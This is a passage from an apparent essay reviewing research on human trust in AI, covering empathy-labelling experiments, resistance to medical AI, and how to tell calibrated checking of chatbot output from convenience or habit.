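| Users care about performance alone and judge it by the record | No | No |
| Users infer performance from understanding where the record runs out | No, or only slightly | Yes |
| Users want understanding for its own sake, or don't believe the record | Yes | Yes |

The number of right answers people expect would help separate the two explanations in the last row. If both groups expect eight out of ten right answers on ordinary leases but one group still switches less, doubts about the record can't easily explain the difference.

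The test needs far more people than most of these studies had in each group. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. A sensible target for *d* is 0.2, about the size of the link between attributed intelligence and switching in Colombatto and colleagues' study. That would be about 7 percentage points if switch rates varied as much as they did in that study. With unrounded values, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 393 people per group and 786 in all. If the researchers had to exclude as many people as Colombatto and colleagues did, they would need to recruit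 about 480 per group. With 150 per group, about the number in Chen and colleagues' second study, the chance of detecting a difference of this size would be only about 41%.

A sample of 393 people per group is enough only if the reading changes people's beliefs a lot. If it moves belief in understanding by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of belief moves trust by 0.2 standard deviations, the groups would differ in trust by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each. Stone's finding that a news story about ChatGPT didn't change how people rated its mind suggests a real risk that the reading will change belief too little. It would be much cheaper to pilot several versions of the two pages first and keep the pair that changes belief the most.

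The researchers should then compare everyone who read one page with everyone who read the other, including people who weren't persuaded. Dropping the unpersuaded would repeat the problem of sorting people by the motive they perceived, because people who change their minds easily may differ from the rest in how readily they take advice. The researchers should also recruit people who use chatbots several times a week, since theirs is the trust the study is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues screened such people out of their second study.

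## When feeling understood is part of the help

Someone who only wants to know Colombia's population has little reason to care whether the source understands the figure, since it is the same whoever looks it up. Comfort may be different. Suppose the second tenant's landlord shouts at her on the stairs, and that night she tells her chatbot what happened. It replies that anyone would feel shaken after that. If a friend had written this, part of the help would be that the friend understood what she was going through and cared. The tenant thinks the chatbot only strings words together. She might find its reply worthless for that reason, or it might make her feel better anyway.

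### One reply with two labels

Psychologists study this with labelling experiments. Everyone gets the same reply, but researchers randomly tell some people that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. If one group feels more comforted, the difference must come from what people believe about the source.

The experiment can't show which belief matters, because the label changes several at once. People who think a human wrote to them may assume that the writer understood them, but also that she put effort into the reply, cared about them, or once had a similar landlord. They may also expect better advice from her, or worry that she thinks less of them.

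Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both the label and the real author. In the first part, 501 people recorded a description of a complex situation in their lives. Some got a reply from another participant, whom the researchers had asked to make them feel understood. Others got one of similar length from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The label was true for some people and false for others. A Korean course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Practice in experiments and statistical analysis"), re-analyses the answers of the 455 people in the final data. The table shows how two things changed their ratings, which ran from 1 to 7:

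| Rating | Effect of an AI label | Effect of AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| The reply captured what I said | −0.32 | +0.69 |
| I feel heard | −0.68 | +0.57 |
| The responder understood me | −0.70 | +0.72 |
| Closeness, connection and trust, averaged | −0.93 | +0.64 |

Bing Chat wrote better replies than the human participants did, which made people feel better understood, but labeling a reply as AI-written reduced that feeling by about the same amount. When replies were labeled correctly, people felt equally well understood by the AI and by the person.

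The label lowered ratings of accuracy the least. People mostly accepted that an AI had got their story right, but they felt much less close to it. This suggests they wanted something besides accuracy. But accuracy ratings also fell slightly, so some of the loss could come from people rating anything an AI produces lower.

The label's effect also depended on how people felt about Bing Chat. For someone with a neutral attitude, the AI label lowered the feeling of being heard by 0.90 points. For someone who rated Bing Chat +2 on a scale from −3 to 3, the model predicts a drop of only 0.08. If people rated Bing Chat after reading the reply, a comforting message under its name may have made them like it more, so the smaller drop wouldn't necessarily mean that fans of AI don't mind the label.

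Participants also rated how well Bing Chat could understand feelings, which is close to the belief this investigation needs to measure, but the score in the data averages that rating with six others, including ratings of memory and planning.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote all the replies. People found the replies more empathic when they thought a human had written them. They rated the replies lower if they suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI.

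Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, which go beyond working out what someone feels. Users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) drew a similar distinction between human and AI empathy.

This reverses the position of the two tenants. The first tenant's certainty that her chatbot feels nothing gave her no reason to reject its factual advice, but it may matter more when she wants comfort. The second tenant's doubt about whether her chatbot grasps meaning may then matter less, provided the reply fits her situation.

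To test this, researchers could use a third label to tell participants that a kind volunteer who doesn't speak their language chose the reply by following rules. The volunteer would be like the person in Searle's Chinese room, but would care about the participant. If people felt as comforted by this volunteer as by an ordinary one, understanding would matter little once care was present.

### Choosing a human and preferring the machine's reply

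People in distress can usually choose where to turn, unlike participants in labelling experiments, who take whatever they are given. When participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues had that choice, they consistently chose a human for emotional engagement. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply instead of getting a chatbot's at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. These participants were willing to give up an immediate reply, which is stronger evidence of what people value than a rating would be. But waiting is easier in an experiment than when someone is upset late at night.

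In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found a weaker preference. In their first three studies, people imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. They chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and got a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. A person or ChatGPT then answered up to two of the six.

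Across the four studies, people chose the human over the AI 57% to 62% of the time, yet they said the AI's replies made them feel more heard. The gap was 0.84 points out of 7 when the human writers were undergraduates. It shrank to 0.21 when the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some written by trained crisis responders. So part of the AI's advantage came from being compared with weaker human replies. People also rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI for the situations it handles best.

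A preference of 57% is weak. Someone offered 20 choices in a row may try both decks out of curiosity, which would pull the figure towards 50%. The average also hides differences between people. In the fourth study, 48% chose the human most of the time, 26% chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly.

One popular explanation for preferring empathy from humans is that it takes effort, which shows the recipient that she matters. But when Wenger and colleagues asked participants about effort, they thought the AI had put in more than the humans. Participants may have been judging the text alone, or answering as if the AI were a person. Either way, an AI label does not always make a reply seem effortless.

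### When it helps that nobody is there

Some people might prefer a listener without a mind. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had 600 employed Americans imagine that a traffic jam had made them late for work. The participants heard a recording of a rude supervisor, wrote about it to either a coworker or an AI system, and then heard the same recorded words of support. Those who thought the support came from an AI were less afraid that the supporter would judge them (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73).

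A coworker might gossip, so a second study with 1,099 people added a stranger at a support hotline as a comparison. The AI label still lowered fear of judgement and anxiety. Then 448 people described a real bad encounter and got one live reply, from either a person or GPT-3.5. Those who got the AI's reply were again less afraid of judgement, but there was no significant difference in anxiety, stress or mood. Any wider emotional benefit is therefore much less certain than the reduction in fear of judgement.

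These results don't contradict those of Rubin and colleagues. The tenant can think a friend's sympathy is worth more than a chatbot's and still find it easier to admit to the chatbot that she shouted back.

### Medical advice

Patients may want comfort from a doctor, but they also want the right diagnosis. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that people were less likely to use healthcare, and would pay less for it, if an AI provided it. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI is less able than a human to account for what is unusual about a patient.

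Their later experiments fit this explanation well. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted the AI more. The effect of this worry disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

A patient with this worry may want understanding only because she fears that the machine will miss something and get her diagnosis wrong, much as the second tenant might fear that a chatbot will miss an odd clause in her lease. If so, good results should reassure her. Critics argued that people in these experiments clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all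 else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several.

Those experiments came out three years before ChatGPT, but later labelling studies still find a penalty. They find it even though a chatbot that asks about a patient's job, sleep and family history might seem less likely to ignore what is special about her. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI, or both. They rated it 0.27 standard deviations more empathic and 0.28 more reliable with the human label than with the AI label. These effects are small. A randomly chosen person from the human-label group would give a higher empathy rating than one from the AI-label group about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

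Advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI together did no better than advice from an AI alone. This seems to conflict with the finding that resistance disappears when an AI only supports a human. The difference may be who decides. A patient may accept a doctor who consults an AI and then decides for herself, but suspect that a doctor who writes her advice with an AI has just forwarded its answer.

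As with Bing Chat, the label can keep people from seeing how good the writing is. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared replies by ChatGPT and by doctors on an online forum. ChatGPT's replies scored higher for empathy (3.25 against 2.60). Replies also scored higher when people thought a doctor had written them, and the highest scores went to ChatGPT's replies under a doctor's name.

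### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and the decision doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human. The researchers tested this explanation in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. For example, people readily turn to AI to forecast stock prices, but they may want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if the AI is more accurate (MIT Sloan, 2025).

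This explains the medical results quite well. When care is described as personalised, patients lose their reason to insist on a human and stop resisting. It also fits people's willingness to take ChatGPT's advice about population figures, which don't need to be tailored to anyone.

Capability and the need for personal treatment only partly explain why people prefer comfort from humans. In one of Raveendhran and Foulk's studies, people who had not yet received any support rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18. Comfort also seems to call for personal treatment, so people should prefer humans, and they do. But Yin and colleagues gave people replies about their own situations, and people who rated the replies as accurate still felt less heard when they were labeled as AI. Personal treatment is therefore different from being understood. A machine that measures your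 feet treats you personally without understanding you, and "I'm so sorry" may be what you want to hear from a friend even though it could be said to anyone.

The two conditions also leave out the fear of being judged, which can make an AI more appealing when the matter is personal. They also cover only the choice between an AI and a human, but at midnight the tenant may have no one to turn to except a chatbot.

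People's responses to AI may also be less settled than any such rule implies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of only 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and often results from how researchers study it.

### Which of these outcomes is trust?

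Studies of empathy often do not distinguish between thinking that a reply is good, feeling understood, and being willing to depend on the system. Only the last is trust, in the sense of a willingness to be vulnerable.

*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain that measured only the first. They had 84 psychology trainees rate excerpts from therapy conversations. The trainees preferred the AI's excerpts when they didn't know who wrote which. When the researchers swapped the labels, the trainees preferred the excerpts they thought were human, and when they learned the truth, they preferred the real therapists'. But the trainees were reading other people's therapy, so they had no problem of their own for the writer to understand and no stake in the answer.

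Even a question about empathy can measure surprise instead. Raveendhran and Foulk had 499 people talk to the same chatbot and told about half of them that it was a hotline worker. The chatbot's empathy exceeded people's expectations by more when they knew it was an AI. They may not have found it more empathic than the other group did, because people who expect little will be more surprised by a decent reply than people who expect one.

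When the tenant reports feeling understood, she has already received that benefit. She can feel better after a midnight conversation without expecting anything from the next one. Feeling understood or thinking highly of the chatbot's replies may lead her to trust it later, but neither is enough by itself. Choosing a friend over the chatbot doesn't show distrust either, because she may expect both to help but like her friend more.

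Some studies come closer to measuring trust. Yin and colleagues asked how much people trusted the responder, but their score combines the answer with closeness and connection, so the drop of 0.93 points doesn't show how much trust fell. Longoni and colleagues measured willingness to use AI healthcare, which is a better measure of trust because a patient who accepts a diagnosis depends on its being right.

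The closest measure for comfort is in another of Raveendhran and Foulk's studies. They asked 294 people whether they could "really count on this form of support" to feel less anxious, less stressed and in a better mood after bad encounters. Everyone had talked to the same chatbot, but those who knew it was an AI rated it about a third of a standard deviation higher on this measure than those who thought it was a person. So people may be more willing to depend on support when they think it doesn't come from a person.

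This result has other possible explanations. A chatbot is available at any hour, while the same hotline worker may not be there next time. Some people in the hotline worker group may also have suspected that they were talking to a machine, and Rubin and colleagues found that such suspicions lower ratings. In their next study, Raveendhran and Foulk compared a chatbot with real people and found no significant difference in how much participants felt they could count on the support.

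A better test would measure the three outcomes separately, in a situation with something at stake. After the tenant's conversation about the landlord, a researcher could ask her how good the reply was and whether she felt understood. If the chatbot had advised her to wait until the next day before answering him, the researcher could then check whether she did, and whether she returned to the chatbot the next time the landlord shouted.

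## Telling calibrated trust from convenience

The second tenant sends another of the chatbot's letters without looking up the statute it cites, perhaps because she trusts the chatbot and perhaps because it is eleven at night and the housing code is long. It helps to ask whether the check was worth making before inferring anything about her trust from the missing check.

### When a check is worth making

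In a simple model, checking pays when:

chance of an error × loss the error would cause > cost of checking

Suppose one letter in 20 contains a serious mistake, and looking up the law takes time that the tenant values at $5. If a mistake would cost her $200, skipping the check costs her $10 on average, so she should check. If a mistake would cost her only $40, skipping the check costs her $2 on average, so she should send the letter without checking.

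The model assumes a check catches every error. If her check caught only half, it would save $5 on average in the $200 case and she would break even. The model also assumes she cares only about averages. Someone who couldn't pay her rent after losing $200 might sensibly spend more than $10 to avoid the risk.

Checking is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss, which is 2.5% for the $200 letter and 12.5% for the $40 one. The second tenant expects one bad letter in ten, so by her own estimate she should check the $200 letter but not the $40 one. A single unchecked letter therefore reveals very little about her trust, because with $40 at stake she could skip the check while expecting quite a few mistakes.

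### Varying the error rate and the cost separately

Most decisions to skip a check depend on both how accurate the user expects the system to be and how much effort checking takes. The decision reflects trust only if that expectation affects it. A calibrated user checks more when the system makes more errors and also when checking takes less effort. A user driven by convenience responds to the effort but hardly to the error rate, and a habitual user responds to neither. To tell these users apart, researchers have to vary the error rate and the effort of checking separately.

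Suppose they give people a series of letters with $40 riding on each. The system is wrong in either 5% or 20% of letters, and a check costs either $1 or $5. (The sums can be smaller if the proportions stay the same.) If everyone knows the error rate, the model predicts:

| User | 5% wrong, $1 check | 20% wrong, $1 check | 5% wrong, $5 check | 20% wrong, $5 check | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
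| Calibrated | Checks | Checks | Skips | Checks | High for the better system, lower for the worse one |
| Driven by convenience | Checks | Checks | Skips | Skips | Often lukewarm; may fall for the worse system without any more checking |
| Habitual | Skips | Skips | Skips | Skips | About the same for both systems |

The calibrated user and the one driven by convenience behave differently only when the system is bad and checking is expensive. Skipping the check then costs $8 on average and checking costs $5, so the calibrated user checks and the other skips. In a study that used only the better system, the two would behave identically, however much the cost of checking varied. Real people won't switch this sharply, so researchers would compare how often each person checks under each condition.

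Someone who wrongly believes the system never makes mistakes would skip every check, just like the habitual user. Researchers can ask her how many of the next ten letters she expects to be right, then tell her the true error rate. If she starts checking, she had trusted the system because of a false belief. If she accepts the figure and still doesn't check, habit is the better explanation.

Participants also need a fair chance to learn the error rate. After 20 practice letters from the better system, 36% of them would have seen no mistakes, so it is safer to tell participants the system's record as well as show them examples. Researchers should also record whether participants check, for example by logging who opened the statute, because someone who gives a wrong final answer may have checked and missed the mistake.

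### Mazes and meals

The idea that people weigh the effort of checking comes largely from two sets of experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong advice are often choosing how much effort to spend, and that overreliance isn't an inevitable flaw in how people think. They note that people rarely pick a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss.

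The 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accepted more of its wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily trace the path themselves. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance, since people only had to follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. Writing out the same path as a list of turns didn't help. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

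In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to hold trust constant by not telling people, during the main task, how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right. Their experiments are good tests of how the effort of checking and the reward for being right affect behavior. They don't test whether people respond to changes in the AI's error rate, because that rate never changed. A calibrated user and one driven by convenience would both have checked more when checking got easier. The maze-size result is also ambiguous, since people in bigger mazes may have tried to check and got lost. The bonus result is easier to interpret because the mazes were equally hard at both rates of pay.

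In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made it harder to accept an AI's advice without thinking. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, answer on their own first, or click a button to see the suggestion.

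When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three designs that forced them to think. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%. People working without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing people to think recovered only about half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

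Forced thinking also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forced thinking and 56% without it. For the totals to be so close, those who were forced to think must have done worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%, probably because they rejected some good advice along with the bad.

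Trust ratings were 3.72 out of 5 with forced thinking and 3.91 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that reliance can change a lot without much change in trust. Still, people who reported more trust also accepted the wrong ingredient more often.

### Is "cognitive surrender" trust or convenience?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where people hand over one task but keep control of their reasoning. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

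Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Those who had no chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy to 31.5%, a drop of about 14 percentage points. If all of the harm fell on the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, it reduced their accuracy there by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

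Following a chatbot's wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to check it. Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender, but a person might work through the puzzle, reach the same tempting wrong answer and then find that the chatbot agrees. Recording what people wrote down before they consulted the chatbot would help tell these cases apart.

Their third experiment comes closest to the missing half of the test. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. Purely habitual users wouldn't have become more selective in response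 to the rewards and feedback.

The treatment combined feedback, which shows people how often the system is wrong, with money, which gives them a reason to care, so we can't tell which part caused the effect. It also raised accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so people were probably thinking harder in general.

They still followed well over half of the wrong answers, but even this may be less foolish than it looks. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so copying its answer lost people about 10 cents on average, plus half a lottery ticket. Leaving the lottery aside, 10 cents is worth 30 seconds to someone who values her time at $12 an hour, so a puzzle that takes her a minute isn't worth solving. In the control group, right answers earned no bonus, so people had no financial reason to check anything. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational,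 because deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

This also limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the findings as significant for anyone who manages people, but employees usually have more to lose from a mistake than people solving puzzles in a lab.

In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answer when they consulted it. Much of what Shaw and Nave call surrender may therefore reflect too much trust in this particular chatbot rather than convenience. However, people rated their trust after doing the puzzles, and some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

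### Unchecked work in offices and software teams

Surveys can show what people say they do when the stakes are their own rather than set by an experimenter. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 real examples from 319 people who used generative AI at work. The study comes from Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells such tools. Participants said they had thought critically in about 60% of the examples, but this included setting goals and improving prompts as well as checking the output.

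People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with roughly half the odds. They were more likely to report it when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task. General trust in generative AI had no detectable link with critical thinking after adjusting for these task-by-task ratings, so a study that asked only about general trust could have missed the pattern.

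This fits the idea that people check less where they expect fewer errors, so it counts against the view that convenience explains everything. But it doesn't show that their confidence was justified, because nobody measured how often the AI was right. The evidence about what they did is also self-reported, and some people may have rated the AI highly afterward because they hadn't looked for mistakes.

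Software developers seem to be a clearer case of people using tools they distrust. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which covers more than 1,100 professional developers, reports that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code, yet only 48% always verify it before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history).

That goes further than the figures support. A developer who expects 99 out of 100 pieces of code to work doesn't "fully" trust it, and one who checks everything except spelling corrections doesn't "always" verify it. ITPro also dropped the word "always" and wrote that fewer than half of developers review the code before committing it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% neither fully trust the code nor always check it. But that group would include any calibrated user who carefully checks code for the payment system and doesn't check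 code for the colour of a button.

Sonar has an interest in the result, because it sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code. In one chapter of its report, Sonar calls SonarQube "the essential verification layer for AI code". Sonar also says that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code, but companies that buy such a tool may be more careful in other ways. None of this makes the survey wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the questions.

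In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing colleagues' code. The extra effort could explain why some developers skip reviews despite having doubts. To test this, a survey would have to ask each developer how likely they thought one recent piece of code was to fail, how serious a failure would have been, and how long a review would have taken.

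Later reports differ. In August, *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reported that manual checks still decide what reaches users. In November, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reported that verification hadn't kept up. Both could be true of the same team if people still review every release but each reviewer has far more code to read. Teams that ship AI-generated code may also have checked it first.

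### Deadlines, employers and lack of skill

A critic could object that "convenience" is an unfair name for much unchecked use of AI output, because it suggests laziness. A nurse with ten minutes for six patients may accept an AI's summary because she has no time to check it. An employee may have to use the system and meet a quota that leaves no time for checks, and a beginner may not know how to check. All three might use the output without expecting it to be right.

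The objection is a good one, and the model helps make it precise. A deadline raises the cost of checking. An employer can raise a clerk's cost of checking and remove her loss from mistakes, because she may miss her quota if she checks each letter, while the company pays for any mistakes. People who lack skill are less likely to find a mistake when they check. If the tenant would notice only one mistake in five, checking her $200 letter would cost her $5 and save her $2 on average.

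Researchers can separate these causes by changing them one at a time:

- **Deadlines.** They can give a random half of the participants more time for the same work. If those people check more, lack of time was part of the reason.
- **Employers' demands.** They can exempt some employees from the quota, or make them personally responsible for mistakes. A pharmacist in Lee and colleagues' survey double-checked a document because an error could have led to her suspension. Letting employees decline to use the AI at all would show who relies on it only because they must.
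- **Lack of skill.** They can ask everyone to check a set of answers that contains known mistakes, and count how many they find. They can then train half of the participants and see whether those people check more of their ordinary work.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered the share of the chatbot's right answers that people followed from 80.3% to 67.4%. It did not raise the share of wrong answers they followed, which was 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it. Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong, so some people may have run out of time rather than rejected the chatbot's answer. A study of deadlines should therefore record unfinished work separately from rejected advice.

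Combining all of these changes with two error rates and two levels of effort for checking would require 32 groups of participants. It is more practical to run the basic test with four groups first, then add whichever cause seems most likely for the people being studied.

### Three remedies that change different things

Companies and designers who want fewer unchecked mistakes can make checking easier, force people to pause, or have the system flag uncertain answers. Each changes a different part of the decision about whether to check.

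Suppose a housing charity sends 100 letters, of which five contain a mistake that would cost $40, and a full check costs $5. Checking nothing costs $200 in losses, and checking everything costs $500. The table shows what each remedy could do, with invented figures for how well it works:

| Remedy | What it changes | Result for 100 letters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checks, at $1 each | The cost of checking | $100 to check them all, with no losses | People may click through without reading |
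| A pause that takes $1 of time per letter | The cost of accepting an answer quickly | $100 plus any remaining losses, so it must prevent at least three mistakes to be worth it | Slows people down on good letters too |
| Honest warnings on 20 letters, which include four of the five mistakes | The user's estimate of the chance of an error | $100 to check those 20, plus $40 for the missed mistake | Useless if the warnings don't separate good letters from bad ones |

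With both cheap checks and warnings, the charity could spend $20 checking the 20 marked letters and lose $40 on the mistake it missed, for a total of $60. The two work well together because warnings show people which letters to check, and a low price makes those checks worth the money.

The evidence for easier checks is the strongest of the three, but it comes from mazes, where anyone can see a line cross a wall. Few real tasks have mistakes that are so easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues also used explanations that always showed the AI's actual error, but a chatbot may give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

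Forced pauses reduce overreliance, but people tend not to like them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort completed the whole task correctly 11% of the time with forced thinking, compared with 2% without it. For people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't statistically significant.

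Honest warnings bear most directly on calibrated trust because they show people which answers deserve less trust. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, matching an LLM's wording to its confidence seemed to help people judge its answers. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw how confident the AI was did no better than those who saw only its explanation. That AI was simulated, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to warnings from a system with a good record of identifying its own errors.

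The chatbot could give the tenant an easy way to check each citation by linking it to the relevant paragraph of the statute. Researchers could log whether she opens the link, and whether she does so more often when the chatbot has recently been wrong. They should also ask her what the paragraph says, since she might open the link without reading it.
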